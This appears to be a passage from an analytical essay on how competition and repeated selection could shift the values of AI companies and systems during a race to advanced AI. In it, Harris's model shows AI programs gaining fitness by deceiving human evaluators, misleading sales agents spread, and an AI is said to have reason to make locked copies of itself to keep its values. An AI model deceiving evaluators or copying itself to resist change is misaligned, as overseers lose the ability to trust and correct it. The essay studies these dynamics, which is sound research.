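Nine of the 17 changes of leading model were between companies, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced its own model. From February 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI held the lead about four-fifths of the time, and whenever Anthropic or Google took it, OpenAI regained it within three months. So although the leading model changed often, the order among companies was fairly stable during those years.

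The lead has since changed companies at least twice more. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Anthropic regained first place on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to GPT-6 Astra's 169 under a revised scoring method.

Some of these changes are too small to be certain. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It also recalculates old scores as new results arrive. In the edition it used to count 17 leaders, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and never overtook GPT-5.5 Pro, which had 161.3. By September, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, so Claude Fable 5 was listed as a leader. Both editions contain 17 changes, but their lists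 can't be identical.

### Which changes were rounds

In a round of selection among companies, the successful company must gain a larger share of something that lets its traits spread, such as customers, staff or computing power. Epoch AI's index measures only how capable the models are, not these shares. None of the three companies that had held the lead dropped out after losing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November 2026.

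A company can fall far behind its competitors and recover. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among the leading laboratories on its index, behind four American and two Chinese competitors. About ten weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). September would have completed a round if the drop to seventh place had ended Google's participation, but the company kept the money and computing power to try again.

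A company may also gain customers without reaching first place. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra but still came second. GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. A customer who cares about price might switch to it even though the top-ranked model stays the same.

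The nine changes between companies are therefore poor evidence of nine rounds among companies. The changes within OpenAI are better candidates for rounds, but only for rounds among models. When OpenAI replaced o3-pro with GPT-5, it had to decide which traits to keep. If it kept the ones that had attracted customers, selection took place within its own line of models, without any company having to lose its place. We can't tell from a capability score whether OpenAI chose traits this way.

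Even for models, seven weeks is only a rough estimate of the round length. Some leaders hardly count as a new generation. For example, o3-pro scored less than half a point more than o3, and GPT-5 Pro gained even less over GPT-5. Most of the 168 models in the index never led, but a developer may learn what sells from a small, cheap model that never comes near the top. Using successive leads to count rounds could therefore overcount them in one lineage and miss most of them in another.

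### Faster progress may bring faster rounds

A faster takeoff need not mean fewer rounds, because the rounds may shorten along with the race. If each round brings a fixed gain in capability, the number of rounds does not change with takeoff speed.

Let C be the gain in capability that a contender needs to win outright, s the gain in each round, and v the speed of progress. The race takes C/v and each round takes s/v, so

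N = (C/v) / (s/v) = C/s.

The speed cancels out.

As an example, each change of leading model on Epoch AI's index can be counted as a round. The leading score rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in 39 months. The lead changed 17 times, with an average gain of 2.1 points. At ten times the speed, the same rise would have taken about four months, and the lead would still have changed 17 times, roughly once a week.

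Suppose, for illustration, that winning outright takes another 100 points, though no score on this index is known to bring control. The race would last about seven more years at the recent speed of 14 points a year, and less than nine months at 140 points a year. If the average gain per change of leader stayed the same, both races would include about 47 changes of leader.

AI is already helping with research, but it isn't clear how much. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contribution to research could accelerate progress. They also note that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, although this is only one data point.

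The past few years are a small test of whether rounds get shorter when progress speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Among models without this ability, it had risen by 6 points a year. The lead changed five times in the 18 months ending with the release of o1-mini that September, and 12 times in the next 21 months. So the lead changed about twice as often, while progress became somewhat more than twice as fast.

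That is roughly what you would expect if each round brings a fixed gain, but almost all of the increase comes from GPT-4's unusually long lead at the beginning. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and before reasoning models appeared, the lead was already changing about every seven weeks. The later acceleration made little difference to that interval.

The gains also varied, from 0.3 to 6.6 points, and two releases in late 2024, o1-mini and o1, produced about 35 per cent of the total. A point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which makes some scores too high.

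The result N = C/s depends on each round bringing the same gain even when progress speeds up. But developers may keep releasing models at nearly the same intervals, with more progress in each one. If progress became ten times as fast and releases only twice as frequent, each release would bring five times as much capability, and the race would have only a fifth as many rounds, as the timing argument requires. Safety tests, customers' willingness to switch and the time needed to observe results could keep releases from speeding up as much as progress does.

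### Organisations have slower clocks

Rounds among organisations would speed up less than rounds among AI systems. Investors have to agree on terms, courts have to hear both sides, and a new chip factory takes years to build. AI might draft the contracts and design the factory much faster, but that would shorten only part of the process.

To see what difference this makes, suppose that each round has one part that AI can't shorten, f, and another part, c, that becomes m times as fast. The round then takes f + c/m. If the race as a whole also becomes m times as fast, the number of rounds is

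N = (R/m) / (f + c/m) = R / (m × f + c).

The speed has no effect on the number of rounds when f is zero, but a tenfold increase in speed cuts that number by almost nine-tenths when f makes up most of the round.

The table applies the formula to a race that would take six years at today's speed. At ten times that speed it takes about seven months, and at a hundred times about 22 days. The round lengths and their fixed parts are assumptions chosen only to show the pattern.

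| Kind of round | Length today | Part AI can't shorten | Rounds at today's speed | At 10 times the speed | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent variants | 1 day | 1 minute | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| Model releases | 7 weeks | 3 days | 45 | 29 | 6 |
| Funding | 1 year | 9 months | 6 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Replacement of companies | 5 years | 4 years | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Changes of government | 4 years | 4 years | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

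A number below one means the race would probably end before a round was complete. Agents go through almost as many rounds in the 22-day race as in the six-year one. Model releases are in between, because even a fixed delay of three days matters in a three-week race. Investors, voters and bankruptcy courts would have almost no chance to change who is competing.

Hardware trends give some evidence that physical processes don't automatically keep up with software. Growth in newly added computing capacity slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues, while progress on the capability index sped up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a related argument by the researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions of rapid technological change often rely only on AI becoming more capable and lack a serious analysis of how hard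 the predicted technologies are to build.

The fixed parts could still shrink if people let AI systems run organisations. Hendrycks describes a future in which companies give AI agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. An investment fund run this way might move its money every day, and a company could reassign its computing power within hours. Funding would then behave more like model releases in the table. Factories and courts would probably change later, partly because trials could run at software speed only if a government allowed AI to make legal decisions.

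The table also exaggerates the effect of a fast takeoff, because it speeds up the whole race when only the last part would go faster. If companies compete for funding once a year, five funding rounds take place before a takeoff that begins in 2028, and 26 before one that begins in 2049. Shortening takeoff from 18 months to a week would remove only about one and a half rounds in either case.

A ten-year takeoff that begins in 2028 would bring the number of funding rounds to 15, three times as many as with a one-week takeoff.

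Even a fast and early takeoff may not be enough to limit selection among AI systems. Suppose the 18-month takeoff would have included 78 rounds among models. If researchers could compress the same work into one week, all 78 rounds would still take place, each lasting about two hours. If each round took at least three days, only two would fit. The argument that a quick victory limits selection is therefore stronger for the founders of a company or the constitution of a state than for the AI systems they use to win.

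## How far repeated selection shifts values in each round

The 78 rounds of selection that might fit into an 18-month takeoff could make a rare value dominant or leave it rare. The result depends on how much faster the systems or companies that hold the value grow in each round, and how reliably their successors keep it.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose a population of AI systems contains two types, A and B, and every successor belongs to the same type as its predecessor. In one round, each A system leaves a successors on average and each B system leaves b. If the round begins with P systems of type A and Q of type B, it ends with aP and bQ, so the odds between the types change from P/Q to (a/b) × (P/Q). Let w stand for a/b, which is how many times as fast type A grows. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

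log-odds after the round = log-odds before the round + ln w.

If w stays the same, N rounds move the log-odds by N × ln w. Only the ratio between the two growth rates matters, so the shift is the same whether the whole population is growing or shrinking.

A type with 1 per cent of the population has log-odds of about −4.6 (odds of 1 to 99), and it reaches parity with the other type when its log-odds reach 0. Its log-odds rise by ln w each round. If it grows 10 per cent faster than the other type, ln w is about 0.095 and parity takes about 48 rounds. If it grows twice as fast, ln w is about 0.69 and parity takes about 7 rounds. If each round lasts seven weeks, roughly how long a model has recently led Epoch AI's index, parity takes about 6.5 years in the first case and 11 months in the second.

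| Growth compared with the other type, per round | ln w | Rounds from 1 per cent to parity | Time at seven weeks a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent faster | 0.01 | 462 | 62 years |
| 10 per cent faster | 0.095 | 48 | 6.5 years |
| 50 per cent faster | 0.41 | 11 | 18 months |
| Twice as fast | 0.69 | 7 | 11 months |
| Ten times as fast | 2.3 | 2 | 3 months |

In the six-and-a-half-year race that starts in 2023, a type with a 10 per cent advantage would go from 1 per cent to parity just as the race ended.

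The same step in log-odds changes a type's share of the population by different amounts, depending on its current share. With the 10 per cent advantage, the first 24 rounds raise the type from 1 to 9 per cent of the population, the next 24 raise it to about 50 per cent, and another 24 raise it to 91 per cent. Someone who looked at the population after three years might reasonably conclude that little was changing.

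A type's initial rarity gives only limited protection against its spread. With a 10 per cent advantage in each round, a type that starts as one in ten thousand of the population needs about 97 rounds to reach parity, about twice as many as a type that starts as one in a hundred.

In practice w will change from round to round, and the total movement is the sum of ln w over all rounds. A type that grows twice as fast in one round and half as fast in the next ends up where it began. Many rounds therefore move a value far only if they keep pushing it in the same direction.

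The rule also shows that dividing the same growth into shorter rounds adds no selection. If a company's sales grow over a year by a factor 1.5 times its rival's, w is about 1.034 in each of twelve monthly rounds, and the total selection for the year is still ln 1.5. Extra rounds do add selection if each one brings its own full advantage, as when a developer tests many versions of a sales agent every day and copies the winners.

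### Selection and transmission in the Price equation

Successors do not always belong to the same type as their predecessors. The Price equation allows for this by splitting the change in a trait's average into two parts. The selection term is positive when members with more of the trait have more successors. The transmission term measures how successors differ from the predecessors they come from. In symbols,

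f̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) + E(f × Δz),

where z is the amount of the trait that a member has, f is its number of successors, and a bar marks an average over the population. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is also an average over the population. On the left, Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one round to the next. On the right, Δz is the difference between a member and its own successors.

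According to *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014), the covariance and transmission terms add up to exactly the total change, because the transmission term includes every influence apart from selection. When nothing changes in transmission, only the covariance term remains. In *The Price equation program* (2018), this special case gives the change in a type's share of the population, and the log-odds rule describes the same process on a different scale.

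In a group of 100 sales agents, 20 mislead customers. Each misleading agent sells enough to have 1.5 successors on average, while each honest agent has one. The next generation has 110 agents, and if they all resemble their predecessors, 30 of them mislead. Selection has therefore raised the misleading share from 20 to 27.3 per cent. If developers train the habit out of 3 of those 30, the share is 24.5 per cent, because selection adds 7.3 percentage points and the retraining, which changes transmission, removes 2.7. If they correct 8 of the 30, the share stays at 20 per cent even though misleading agents sell more.

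*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of opposition as common in biology, where selection often improves a trait while imperfect copying degrades it. For AI, the same opposition determines how often developers must remove a trait to stop it spreading. While a trait is rare, it spreads only if w × (1 − u) is greater than 1, where w is the relative growth of AIs with the trait and u is the fraction of their successors that lose it. A trait with a 10 per cent advantage stops spreading if developers remove it from one successor in eleven. If the trait doubles growth, they have to remove it from half.

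The transmission term weights each predecessor by its success. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick organisms whose offspring would differ greatly from them, but who have no offspring, so the difference never reaches the population. Similarly, a model that would produce badly distorted successors has no effect on later models if its developer discontinues it. But a slight distortion in the successors of the most popular model could matter a great deal.

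Transmission can also shift values in the same direction as selection. If a new training method makes every successor somewhat more misleading, the average level of misleading behavior rises even if misleading agents sell no better than honest ones. Anyone who saw only that rise could mistake the effect of training for the effect of competition.

### When many rounds can reshape values

Many rounds of selection can reshape a particular value only if Lewontin's conditions hold for that value: it must affect success, successors must inherit it, and new variation in it must keep arising.

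A value affects success only through behaviour. Two companies may differ sharply over what they would do with the world after winning, but if they hire, build and sell in the same way until then, this difference gives neither an advantage and w is 1. A value that makes a company refuse profitable contracts or delay a release is more likely to put it at a disadvantage, but it could also help, for instance by attracting staff who share it or customers who want a cautious supplier. Determining the sign of ln w therefore requires evidence, and the timing argument's assumption that competition erodes good values needs support for each value separately.

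There is little evidence of how far selection shifts values in each round. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists competition among the ways AI agents could acquire undesirable dispositions. It recommends open-ended simulations of selection pressures and studies of how well these simulations match real deployments. Without such measurements, the 10 per cent in the table is only an illustration.

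Under the Price equation, selection can shift a value that correlates with success, even if the value doesn't cause that success. For example, a company that loves art may grow because it happens to have the best chip designers, and its taste for art will gain influence as it grows. Such coincidences can matter in a single round, especially with few contenders, but they are unlikely to push a value in the same direction for 48 rounds, because the next company with excellent chip designers may have no interest in art.

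For repeated selection to shift a value, successors must inherit that particular value. A close overall resemblance to their predecessors is weak evidence that they have. A new model may reuse most of its predecessor's training data but treat customers differently because the developer rewrote a page of instructions. A company's new managers may stop acting on the founder's convictions even though its written charter still states them.

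Selection also reduces the variation it acts on. When a favored type reaches 99 per cent of the population, it has little left to replace. Harris (2026) shows mathematically in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that, without mutation, average success rises only until the whole population has the highest success present at the start. Suppose ten laboratories devote between 5 and 20 per cent of their computing power to safety, and those that devote less grow faster. Selection alone will bring the average down towards 5 per cent. The average can fall below that only if some laboratory tries using less than 5 per cent.

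Without new variation, then, even a long race can only select among the values present at the start, rather than produce values that nobody held. A short race leaves less time for unfamiliar variants to arise, which supports the timing argument in one respect. But this support disappears if AI systems can design very unfamiliar successors in a single round.

### Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors

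Kenneth Harris of University College London's Institute of Neurology built a model for this case. He starts from a biological model in which organisms leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, meaning their rate of reproduction, and the offspring mutate at random in small and approximately reversible ways. Even in this model, a somewhat less fit type with more robust offspring can outgrow the fittest type if most of the fittest type's mutated offspring fail. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

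Harris thinks advanced AI systems may design successors that have little in common with them after one generation, so his model replaces small random mutations with directed jumps on an infinite tree of programs. Each program has some probability of proposing each possible successor, and the process never returns to an earlier program. The number of possible programs is effectively unlimited, since one terabyte of memory can hold any one of more than 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion programs, though very few would work.

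In the model, people control a program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants, but not which successors it proposes. They might base the allocation on how well the program does at other tasks, or on their own judgement after talking to it or testing its successors. In each generation, the total computing power that a program's descendants use grows by their average fitness.

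Fitness doesn't have to rise in this setup. If each program can propose only one successor and each successor is less fit than the last, fitness falls indefinitely. People can refuse to fund a bad successor, but refusing doesn't create a better one.

A program's own success is also a poor guide to how well its line will do. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, X's line is three times as large as Y's. After three generations, X's line has grown by a factor of 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 and Y's by 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, and Y's line keeps doubling while X's stays the same size. Harris measures this long-run growth with the "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a program's line grows per generation if followed indefinitely. A line with a permanently higher exponent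 takes over from one with a lower exponent.

Harris then adds that fitness does rise if every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level that any descendant of the first program can reach or approach.

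For example, suppose the maximum fitness is 2 and η is 5 per cent. Unlocked programs lose at least 5 per cent of their successors to locked copies in each generation, so even the fittest can sustain a growth factor of at most 1.9 outside the locked lines. Once a program with a fitness of 1.95 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in each generation and eventually outnumber everything limited to 1.9. The same process then favors locked copies of still fitter programs, up to the maximum.

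The upper limit on fitness is essential. Without it, a new program can be so successful that its descendants far outnumber all the locked copies made earlier, even if most of its successors have a fitness of zero. Failing programs could then keep making up a large part of the population while average fitness reached new highs. Even with an upper limit, average fitness can rise and fall forever if locking is replaced by a weaker condition, where each program has only a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself.

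Harris next treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the human evaluators, and assumes that successors inherit or change each part independently. If the locking condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, both parts converge to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, a program that maximizes both has a fitness of 12 and outcompetes an equally capable honest program, which has a fitness of 10.

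The result depends on deception having no drawbacks. If evaluators often caught deceptive systems and cut their computing power, selection would work against deception. Deception might also take effort away from useful work, so the fittest program could be only moderately deceptive or not deceptive at all. Whether deception increases fitness depends on how good the evaluators are.

Harris suggests allocating computing power based on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. AI systems might still exploit flaws in the test, but they would gain nothing from deceiving a human judge. This would help less with values that no automated test can measure. Kindness or a love of art would not raise a system's score, and if they took any effort, selection would work against them.

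Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out coalitions, the merging of code from different lines, and communication and strategic interaction among AI systems. It therefore cannot represent a company copying a rival's best idea. His convergence results describe what happens after indefinitely many generations, so they do not show how far fitness or deception would move in 48 rounds. The timing argument depends on that kind of estimate.

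### When successors hardly resemble their predecessors

Large jumps weaken the link between the number of rounds and the amount of change. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) uses the Price equation to argue that if the transmission term is much larger than the selection term, it overwhelms selection, and the result of selection is no longer stable.

The effect appears even with fairly modest jumps. Suppose one type again starts at 1 per cent and grows 10 per cent faster than the other. In one case, all successors keep their predecessor's type. In the other, one successor in ten switches type each round, whichever type its predecessor was.

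| Rounds | Share if successors always keep their type | Share if one in ten switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 20 | 6% | 59% |
| 48 | 49% | 59% |
| 96 | 99% | 59% |

With exact inheritance, the share depends almost entirely on the number of rounds. When switching is included, the share settles at about 59 per cent and changes little after the twentieth round. Most of the rise comes from switching, which would have brought the share to 50 per cent on its own, and selection adds only the last 9 points.

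Switching in this example has no preferred direction, but redesign by an AI system or a developer usually does. Selection over 48 rounds with a 10 per cent advantage moves the log-odds by 4.6. A developer who decides that no successor may mislead customers could undo that shift in one round if the training works. A faulty training method could just as quickly give every successor a trait that competition had never favored. When successors differ this much from their predecessors, the number of rounds predicts little about the winner's values, which may end up far from their starting point even after a short race.

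Hendrycks expects successive systems to resemble each other more closely than Harris does, but Harris is writing about systems that redesign themselves more thoroughly. Each could be right about a different period. If inheritance is strong before takeoff and weak during it, the 37 seven-week rounds of the first five years might shape values more than the 78 weekly rounds of takeoff. Locked copies would restore strong inheritance, and an AI system that wanted to preserve its values would have a reason to make them.

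### The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic are a measured example of unequal growth. Companies often report a "run rate", typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). OpenAI's was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and over $40 billion by August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate* (2026).

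Anthropic's revenue grew about 7.2-fold in seven months, while OpenAI's doubled. The ratio of their revenues went from 20:9 in OpenAI's favor to 65:40 in Anthropic's. The ratio of their growth factors, w, was therefore about 3.6, and the log-odds moved by 1.28 in Anthropic's favor. A type with a 10 per cent advantage per round would need more than 13 rounds to gain as much.

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. That would have put OpenAI slightly ahead again and erased more than two-fifths of Anthropic's gain in about two months. In October, OpenAI told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), most of the discrepancy came from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, which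 includes sales through cloud partners such as Amazon. OpenAI normally leaves such sales out.

The table compares the versions. It uses Anthropic's July figure in the last three rows, so the two September rows probably understate Anthropic's position.

| Figures used | OpenAI | Anthropic | Log-odds, Anthropic to OpenAI | Change since end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | −0.80 | |
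| Reports of August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| September, first report | $70 billion | $65 billion | −0.07 | 0.72 |
| September, October's figure | $50 billion | $65 billion | 0.26 | 1.06 |

A constant difference in accounting methods wouldn't distort the change in log-odds, but switching methods partway through would. If Anthropic's method always gave a figure 40 per cent higher than OpenAI's would, the log-odds would be too high by ln 1.4 at both dates, and the change would still be correct. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* cites a Financial Times report that the $40 billion figure for August also included an adjustment to match Anthropic's method. If the $20 billion figure for the end of 2025 did not, OpenAI grew more slowly than it appeared to. Scaling the August figure down in the same proportion as September's gives about $29 billion, which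 raises Anthropic's gain in log-odds from 1.28 to about 1.6.

Quarterly revenue is a better check than a projection from a single month. In 2025, OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.5 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter. The log-odds therefore rose from about −1.1 to 0.54, then hardly moved in the third quarter because both companies grew by nearly half. This suggests that a large w in one period does not guarantee a large w in the next. Projecting the first seven months of run rates forward would have made Anthropic four times as large as OpenAI by the end of the year.

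The run rates are unaudited, and several of OpenAI's figures come from unnamed people. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of the share that lets a company's traits spread. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so use of its models grew faster than its sales. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The commitments may cover different periods, but the gap between them is much narrower than the gap in revenue. Investors can keep a company's share of computing power high while its share of sales falls.

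These figures don't show that values caused the difference in growth. Bloomberg attributes OpenAI's strong third quarter to new models, lower prices and agents that automate work, and the Hindustan Times attributes OpenAI's later slowdown largely to the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Values might have influenced some of those products, but two companies are too few to separate the effect of values from everything else. Every trait that Anthropic has and OpenAI lacks gained ground in the first half of 2026, whether it helped sales, hurt them or had no effect.

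## How strongly a single winner-take-all contest selects

In a winner-take-all contest, the winner's share of power goes to 100 per cent at once, and the losers' values get no second chance, even if they would have done better later. By contrast, when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, OpenAI kept its staff, computers and investors and could try again the next quarter. Unequal growth selects far more slowly than a winner-take-all contest, since a type with a 10 per cent advantage per round needs 48 rounds to go from half of a population to 99 per cent.

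A winner-take-all contest selects for a value only to the extent that the value changes its holder's chance of winning. A lottery among five companies, for example, would give everything to one of them without favoring any value. To measure how strongly a contest selects, one can imagine it repeated many times and ask how far the average winner would differ from the average contender.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence and assumes that the loser gets no second chance. This is a strong assumption, and the paper lists it as a limitation because the loser might still try to build its own system.

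### The winner comes from the field

The winner of a contest must be one of its entrants. If five companies compete and all of them are honest with their customers, an honest company will win, however much lying would have helped. The winner also can't hold any value more strongly than the contender who holds it most strongly.

Suppose that competitiveness, meaning everything that helps a contender win, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the most competitive contender always wins. The standard deviation measures how widely contenders differ, and about two-thirds of a normal population lies within one standard deviation of the average. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected best of two random draws at 0.56 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of five at 1.16. Its approximation formula gives 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for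 a hundred.

A value moves with competitiveness only as far as the two correlate. If r is their correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, then

expected shift in the value = r × expected best of n.

For example, if willingness to deceive correlates with competitiveness at 0.3, the winner among five contenders will on average be 0.3 × 1.16 = 0.35 standard deviations more willing to deceive than the average contender, or at about the 64th percentile.

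| Contenders | Expected best | Shift in a value if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.6 | Most bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.51 | 6.6 |

The last column measures selection in bits of information. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing one of n contenders provides at most log₂ n bits. For five contenders, the limit is about 2.3 bits, enough to settle about two yes-or-no questions about the winner's values. Any other features of those values must come from what the contenders were already like or from chance.

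More contenders make selection stronger, but with diminishing returns. tsvibt (2022) explains in *The power of selection* that the best of n draws is roughly as rare as a one-in-n event. A one-in-a-thousand draw lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and a one-in-a-million draw only about 4.7. Miller and Goldberg apply the same kind of calculation in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* to genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution. Many of these programs repeatedly pick a small group of candidates and keep the best one, and larger groups make selection stronger.

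Individual winners would also vary around the average shift. With five contenders and a correlation of 0.3, the winner would be less willing to deceive than the average contender in about 36 per cent of contests. The winner also usually wouldn't be the contender most willing to deceive. In Gwern's simulations, with a correlation of about 0.25, the best of five on one trait was also the best on the other about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The correlation would have to be about 0.66 for this to happen half the time.

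### How much luck decides

The most competitive contender doesn't always win. Roussel and colleagues give the chance that one of two states wins as a logistic curve,

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/s)),

where D is the state's advantage over its rival and s is the amount of uncertainty. If s is very small, the slightest advantage guarantees victory, and if s is very large, the contest is close to a coin toss. The odds of winning are e^(D/s) to 1, so the log-odds are simply D/s.

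Suppose two contenders are equally capable, but one has scruples that put it at a disadvantage. Let s measure how much luck affects the contest. The scrupulous contender wins 38 per cent of the time if its disadvantage is half of s, and 12 per cent of the time if it is twice s. The same scruples can therefore be a mild handicap or a severe one, depending on how much luck is involved.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state can race or pause to make its AI as safe as possible, and pausing while its rival races sets it back by 0.15 on the scale of D. If the two states have equal capabilities, the one that pauses while the other races wins 18 per cent of contests when s is 0.1 and 32 per cent when s is 0.2. A large lead gives a state more room for caution. If s is 0.1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it wins 95 per cent of contests when both states race and 82 per cent when it alone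 pauses.

These percentages show how the mechanism works, but they don't measure how much a state actually loses by being cautious. The 0.15 comes from an estimate that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The model uses the same number for the speed that a state gains by racing, but the two may differ. A precaution could greatly reduce the danger and delay a state by a few days, or barely reduce it and cause a delay of a year.

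Gan uses the same curve for competition between AI laboratories, but measures the advantage in months of lead and allows any number of rivals. Here s is about 13 months. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the commercial prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Customers may still switch to a later model.

In this model, a single contest would select only weakly against moderate caution but would almost eliminate extreme caution. If one laboratory cuts the share of its computing power that it uses for capability research from 50 to 25 per cent while its two rivals stay at 50 per cent, it finishes takeoff about four months later and its chance of winning falls from 33 to 27 per cent. If it instead adopts the almost complete restraint that would be best for all three together, it finishes about 49 months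 after its rivals and its chance of winning is about 1 per cent.

With more contenders, one ruthless company can have a large effect. Suppose four of five equally capable companies have scruples that put them at a disadvantage of 2s. The fifth has no scruples and wins 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if all five had the same scruples. If the disadvantage is half of s, it wins 29 per cent of the time.

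DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The results show how hard it can be to separate ability from luck. According to *SoK* (2026), a high score was some evidence that a team's design worked, but a low score could reflect weak capability, a technical outage or a poor choice of strategy. Two large research teams took similar approaches, and one team's system ran reliably through all seven phases while reliability problems kept much of the other's work from being scored. A very small team built an effective system with few resources. Even with detailed scores, the organisers of such a contest would struggle to say which qualities it had rewarded.

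Luck also weakens the shift in values that a large field can produce, which is why Miller and Goldberg extended their model to contests with noisy scores. If luck varies as much as competitiveness does, the winner among five contestants is only 1.16 / √2 = 0.82 standard deviations above average in competitiveness, and the shift in willingness to deceive falls from 0.35 to about 0.25.

### One sharp contest can equal several noisy ones

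Changes in log-odds add up across contests if each contest starts from the result of the last. Suppose half of the companies in a large market have scruples that put them at a disadvantage of 0.5s in every round. Each round multiplies their odds by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so their share falls from 50 per cent to 38, 27, 18 and then 12 per cent over four rounds. A scrupulous company has the same 12 per cent chance of winning a single contest in which its scruples put it at a disadvantage of 2s.

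Contests don't add up in this way if all that matters is who wins most of them. A company that wins each noisy contest 38 per cent of the time would win a best-of-three series 32 per cent of the time, rather than 18 per cent, because it can lose once and still win the series.

The same arithmetic gives the number of rounds of ordinary growth that would match one decisive contest.

| Disadvantage in the contest | Chance of beating an otherwise equal rival | Rounds of growth with the same effect, at 10 per cent a round |
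|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × s | 38% | 5 |
| 0.75 × s | 32% | 8 |
| 1.5 × s | 18% | 16 |
| 2 × s | 12% | 21 |
| 4.6 × s | 1% | 48 |

The second and third rows correspond to the state that pauses in the model of Roussel and colleagues. At seven weeks a round, the 16 rounds in the third row would take more than two years. A one-week takeoff that ended in such a contest would select against caution as strongly as those 16 rounds.

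Scrupulous companies left with 12 per cent of a market may still recover if conditions change, but a contender with a 12 per cent chance of winning a final contest loses everything about seven times out of eight.

A long race can also end in a final contest. If that contest selects equally strongly in long and short races, it adds the same amount to the log-odds in both, and the earlier rounds of the long race add their own effects. A strongly selective final contest therefore undermines the claim that a short race leaves values almost unchanged, but it doesn't make a long race safer.

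### Selection before the race begins

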